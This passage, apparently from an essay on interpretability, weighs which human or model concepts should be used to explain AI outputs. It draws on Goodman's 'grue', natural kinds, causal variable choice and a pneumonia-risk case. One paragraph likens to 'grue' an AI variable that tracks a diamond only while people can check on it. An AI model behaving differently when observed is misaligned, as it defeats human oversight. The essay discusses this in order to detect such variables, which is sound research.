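- The model's concepts must rise when the user's do, which is a stricter form of the monotonicity needed for transferring names.
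- Nothing but these concepts may affect the output.
- The model must combine the concepts simply enough for the user to follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

If people's concepts vary as much as the experiments on words like "penguin" suggest, this reasoning favours a separate vocabulary for each reader. Madsen and colleagues hope that individuals will eventually be able to define and extend the vocabularies that models use to explain themselves.

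The second requirement is harder to meet. A user's words may leave out something the task needs, as the flat-Earth traveller's did, and the model must then either perform worse or use information those words don't name. Personal vocabularies also make it harder for people to discuss a model. Two readers with different explanations of the same decision may not know whether they disagree about the model or only about words.

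The first problem affects experts' vocabularies less, because experts have tested their distinctions against what happens in their field. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, using radiologists' concepts didn't reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, while using lists of visible attributes reduced it on birds. Experts can also judge whether a model's intermediate value is wrong, which they must do before they can correct it. But experts on the same subject can divide it differently, as Chicago's taxonomists, landscapers and park workers did with trees. People affected by an expert's decisions may also care about distinctions that the profession ignores.

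### One library for everyone

The main argument for a single public library is that it makes explanations comparable. Madsen and colleagues' version of it has roughly these steps:

1. Many networks can fit the same data equally well but work differently inside.
2. An explanation of one training run may therefore not apply to the next, even if both are accurate.
3. If every run must express its output through the same named concepts, and everyone calculates the concepts' contributions in the same way, people can compare the runs item by item.

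This matters to anyone who follows a model through successive versions. An auditor who finds that "medical advice" contributed heavily in March can look up the same variable in June, whereas a sparse autoencoder feature from March might have no counterpart in June's dictionary.

However, variables with the same name may not have the same meaning. Two runs may leak different information into the variable called "medical advice", so its contributions would measure different things in each run. Explanations can also disagree when the models use the same feature. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that models with nearly equal accuracy can give a feature opposite effects, one counting it in favour of an outcome and the other against. A fixed library helps people notice such a disagreement but doesn't remove it.

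The designers of a public library also have to settle disputed categories before anyone has used the model. Someone at Guide Labs had to decide which 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups to include. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "ontological harm" for the damage done by systems that narrow what people consider possible to think or talk about. In the paper's example, a botanist picturing a tree may think of the nutrients it exchanges with fungi, and a spiritual healer may think of trees that whisper to one another. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, it produced a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. Adding that the request came from Iran changed the style but left the tree much the same.

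GPT-4o had no concept library and still had the problem, so leaving the concepts to training does not avoid it. Haghighi and colleagues found that chatbots tend not to present alternative views even when the training data contain them. A published list at least lets critics see what it includes and object. But the list would be hard to change, because adding a concept requires new labels for the training text and probably further training.

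### Does the world favour some variables?

Nobody would need to choose between readers if the world itself had a correct set of variables. A puzzle by Nelson Goodman challenges this idea, and Garrabrant adapted its word "grue" for the coloured symbol. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that something is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and observed after that. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, yet people infer that emeralds observed after 2050 will be green, not blue as they would be if they were grue.

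The date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to prefer "green", because "green" also needs a date when it is defined from different starting words. If "bleen" means blue before 2050 and green afterwards, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before 2050 and bleen afterwards".

Goodman's answer was that "green" has a record of successful use, which he called entrenchment. W. V. O. Quine thought natural selection had given people a sense of similarity that tends to work. Both answers favour existing human vocabularies, but mainly in situations like those where the words or instincts have already worked. They offer less support for using the same words to describe how a language model plans a proof.

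*Counterfactuals and Grue* discusses another popular reply. If nobody had observed a green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. In an AI, a variable that tracks the diamond in the vault only while people can check on it resembles grue. We can expose such a variable by asking what would happen without the check, but not by using labelled examples.

David Lewis gave the most ambitious answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that every possible collection of things corresponds to a property, but that only a small minority, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. These perfectly natural properties account for real similarities and appear in the laws of nature. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply they can be defined from the perfectly natural ones. By this standard, green is far more natural than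 grue. Lewis also thought that naturalness helps fix what words mean. If two meanings fit everything people have said, the more natural one is the better candidate.

If Lewis is right, possible vocabularies have an objective ranking, with fundamental physics at the top. But that vocabulary would be useless to most readers. Nobody can write out "sarcasm" or "pneumonia" in terms of particles, so the ranking gives a designer little practical help in choosing between rival definitions of either.

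### Several correct classifications

In *Scientific Classification*, John Dupré accepts that a successful classification must reflect real similarities and differences, but doubts that any one classification is uniquely best. One biologist may group organisms by ancestry, while another may group worms, fungi and some bacteria together because they all consume decaying matter. Both groupings support true predictions, though each puts together organisms that the other separates. Dupré calls this view promiscuous realism. Taylor (2019) gives the example of a bear from Alaska's ABC islands, which biologists can correctly assign to more than one species depending on what they want to explain.

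This doesn't make every classification acceptable. Taylor also argues that both biologists and ordinary speakers should give up the category "fish".

Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, argues that an account of species that integrates the different criteria is a real alternative to Dupré's pluralism. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, agrees that human interests have a legitimate role in defining kinds, but argues that this fits the view that kinds are conventions better than it fits traditional realism. Chakravartty objects to calling such classifications real, but a designer can largely leave that question open. On either view, facts limit which classifications work, and interests help to decide among those that do.

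### Causal variables

Designers might look for the variables that correctly describe what causes what in one domain, which is a more modest goal than finding Lewis's natural properties. A model that uses those variables should predict the effects of actions, including actions its training data didn't cover. That would help every reader, whatever words they prefer.

But the causal facts may not single out one set of variables either. *Green and grue causal variables* builds on a result by Peter Spirtes, who showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. For example, suppose a heater running at fixed power keeps a room 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. One can describe this with the outdoor and indoor temperatures, or with the outdoor temperature and the difference between the two. Each description translates exactly into the other, but in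 the first, the outdoor temperature affects the indoor temperature, while in the second, neither variable affects the other.

The essay considers whether the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, could settle the choice. In the heater example, the answer from intervention depends on what a person can control. Someone with a thermostat can set the indoor temperature directly, while someone who can only adjust the heater's power sets the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. *The problem of variable choice* (2016) takes the more hopeful view that some variables are better than others for causal analysis. That seems right, since both descriptions of the heater are better than one that adds the room's temperature to its owner's age. But causal facts can rule out many bad sets of variables and still leave several good ones.

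### What competent observers share

A designer could also keep only the concepts that all competent observers share. If people with different training, or even different kinds of mind, arrive at the same concept, it probably reflects something about the domain, and building it in favours nobody.

However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different cultures may classify things alike either because the categories are objective or because human minds find them salient. Either kind of agreement is enough for explaining a model to people. But agreement based on what humans find salient gives no reason to expect that an AI would form the same concepts by itself, or could use them without losing accuracy.

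The overlap may also be tiny. Suppose one observer of the set {0, 1, 2, 3} sees only whether a number is small (0 or 1) or large (2 or 3), and another sees only whether it is even or odd. Each has a useful concept, but they share none, because any question both can always answer has the same answer for all four numbers. Real observers overlap more than this, but the designer still has to decide who counts as competent, and adding an observer can shrink the shared vocabulary but never enlarge it.

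### A pneumonia model with three readers

A medical case shows how the candidates differ in practice. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent those patients home.

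Suppose that a clinician, a patient and a regulator all want to read such a model.

| Reader | Question | Variables needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Why does this patient count as low-risk? | blood oxygen, breathing rate, asthma, likely treatment |
| Patient | Is it safe for me to go home? | how ill I am, warning signs, who can look after me |
| Regulator | Does the model underestimate the risk for some groups? | age, sex, ethnicity, hospital |

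A model with the clinician's variables could serve the patient fairly well. "Your breathing is too weak for you to go home" follows from the blood oxygen and breathing rate, just as temperature follows from the energies of particles. The measurements can't be recovered from that explanation, so it makes sense to build in the clinician's variables and derive the patient's simpler terms from them. But some facts, such as whether anyone is at home to help, can't be derived from clinical measurements.

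The regulator's categories cut across the clinician's. A patient's ethnicity can't be deduced from their blood oxygen, or the reverse. The regulator can still use hospital records to compare the model's errors between groups, even if the model has no internal variable for ethnicity. But the regulator would have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it infers ethnicity from other data and uses it.

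The other candidates also fall short here. A public library would let the regulator compare models from different hospitals, but it would need a fixed list of ethnic groups, which some patients would reject. The concepts that all three readers share, such as age, leave out most of what predicts death. The causal variables would separate how dangerous an illness is from how much treatment helps, which the model failed to do. But if nearly every patient with asthma received intensive care, we can't tell from the records what would have happened without it. Even the clinician's vocabulary helps only if a clinician reads the explanation and notices that the effect of asthma has the wrong sign.

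### What the explanation is for

Shani argues that the right balance between human concepts and a model's own depends on the intended use, and that designers rarely make this choice explicit. Three common uses have quite different requirements.

An audit needs concepts that stay the same between versions of a model and that the developer didn't choose alone. It also needs categories that the model is not supposed to use, so that auditors can check whether the model uses them.

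Correcting a model requires concepts that a person can judge and that can be changed without disturbing much else. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a procedure that first identifies the concepts and training documents behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and then suppresses those concepts while the model runs. The right level of detail depends on the fault. Suppressing "chemistry" would probably block the instructions but also spoil harmless answers, while suppressing a very narrow concept might fail to block a reworded request.

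A closed human vocabulary is unsuitable for discovery because it excludes the unnamed distinctions that the reader hopes to find. Guide Labs could find thousands of unlabelled concepts in Steerling-8B only because the design allowed for concepts without human labels.

Stating the purpose therefore rules out some candidate decompositions, but it may not leave just one. Two regulators can both want to detect discrimination but disagree about which groups to distinguish. Philosophers of biology similarly dispute whether a discipline's shared aims can limit the number of legitimate classifications. *Radical Pluralism, Classificatory Norms and the Legitimacy of Species Classifications* argues that these aims matter but are not enough to prevent an extreme pluralism. A single model may also serve all three purposes during its lifetime, and whoever ranks those purposes makes much of the choice of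 decomposition.

### Several vocabularies in one model

A model can support two vocabularies with little extra computation if each is a simple function of the other. For example, doctors describe blood pressure either by its highest and lowest values in each heartbeat, S and D, or by its average M and the difference P = S − D. A standard approximation for the average is M = (S + 2D)/3, so a reading of 120 over 80 has an average of about 93 and a difference of 40.

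Suppose a model computes a risk score as 0.02S + 0.01D. Substituting the other variables gives 0.03M + 0.01P, which is the same score for every patient. For this reading, the explanations are:

| Vocabulary | First contribution | Second contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest pressure | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Average and difference | 2.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Both explanations are exact, and neither reduces accuracy. But a reader can't compare the 0.8 in one with the 0.4 in the other, and "change one variable and hold the other fixed" means something different in each. For example, raising only the lowest pressure by 10 raises the average by 6.7 and reduces the difference by 10. Readers who use different variables therefore need to agree on which ones a test changes and holds fixed before they can agree on its result.

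Supporting two vocabularies is harder when they cut across each other, because the model must represent enough detail for both and someone must label the training data twice. For a model like Steerling-8B, that could mean another annotator and another pass through 11 billion chunks. The two sets of concepts would also have to share the 32 places that the model gives to known concepts at each position, unless the designer raised the limit, which would make every explanation longer.

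Overlapping concepts also make it harder to tell how much each one contributes to a model's output. In the FineWeb library, "Christianity" and "Religion" occur together in about 2.2 million chunks. If two variables nearly always appear together, a model can shift weight between them with little effect on its output, so their separate contributions may differ between training runs. Adding a second library would create many more such pairs.

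A developer who can choose between vocabularies can also use that choice to hide a fault. If an explanation in one vocabulary shows a large contribution from "ethnicity", another may spread the same effect over "postcode", "first language" and "type of insurance", each with a small, innocent-looking share. A regulator could guard against this by naming the audit vocabulary before the developer produces any explanations, while leaving clinicians and patients free to use others.
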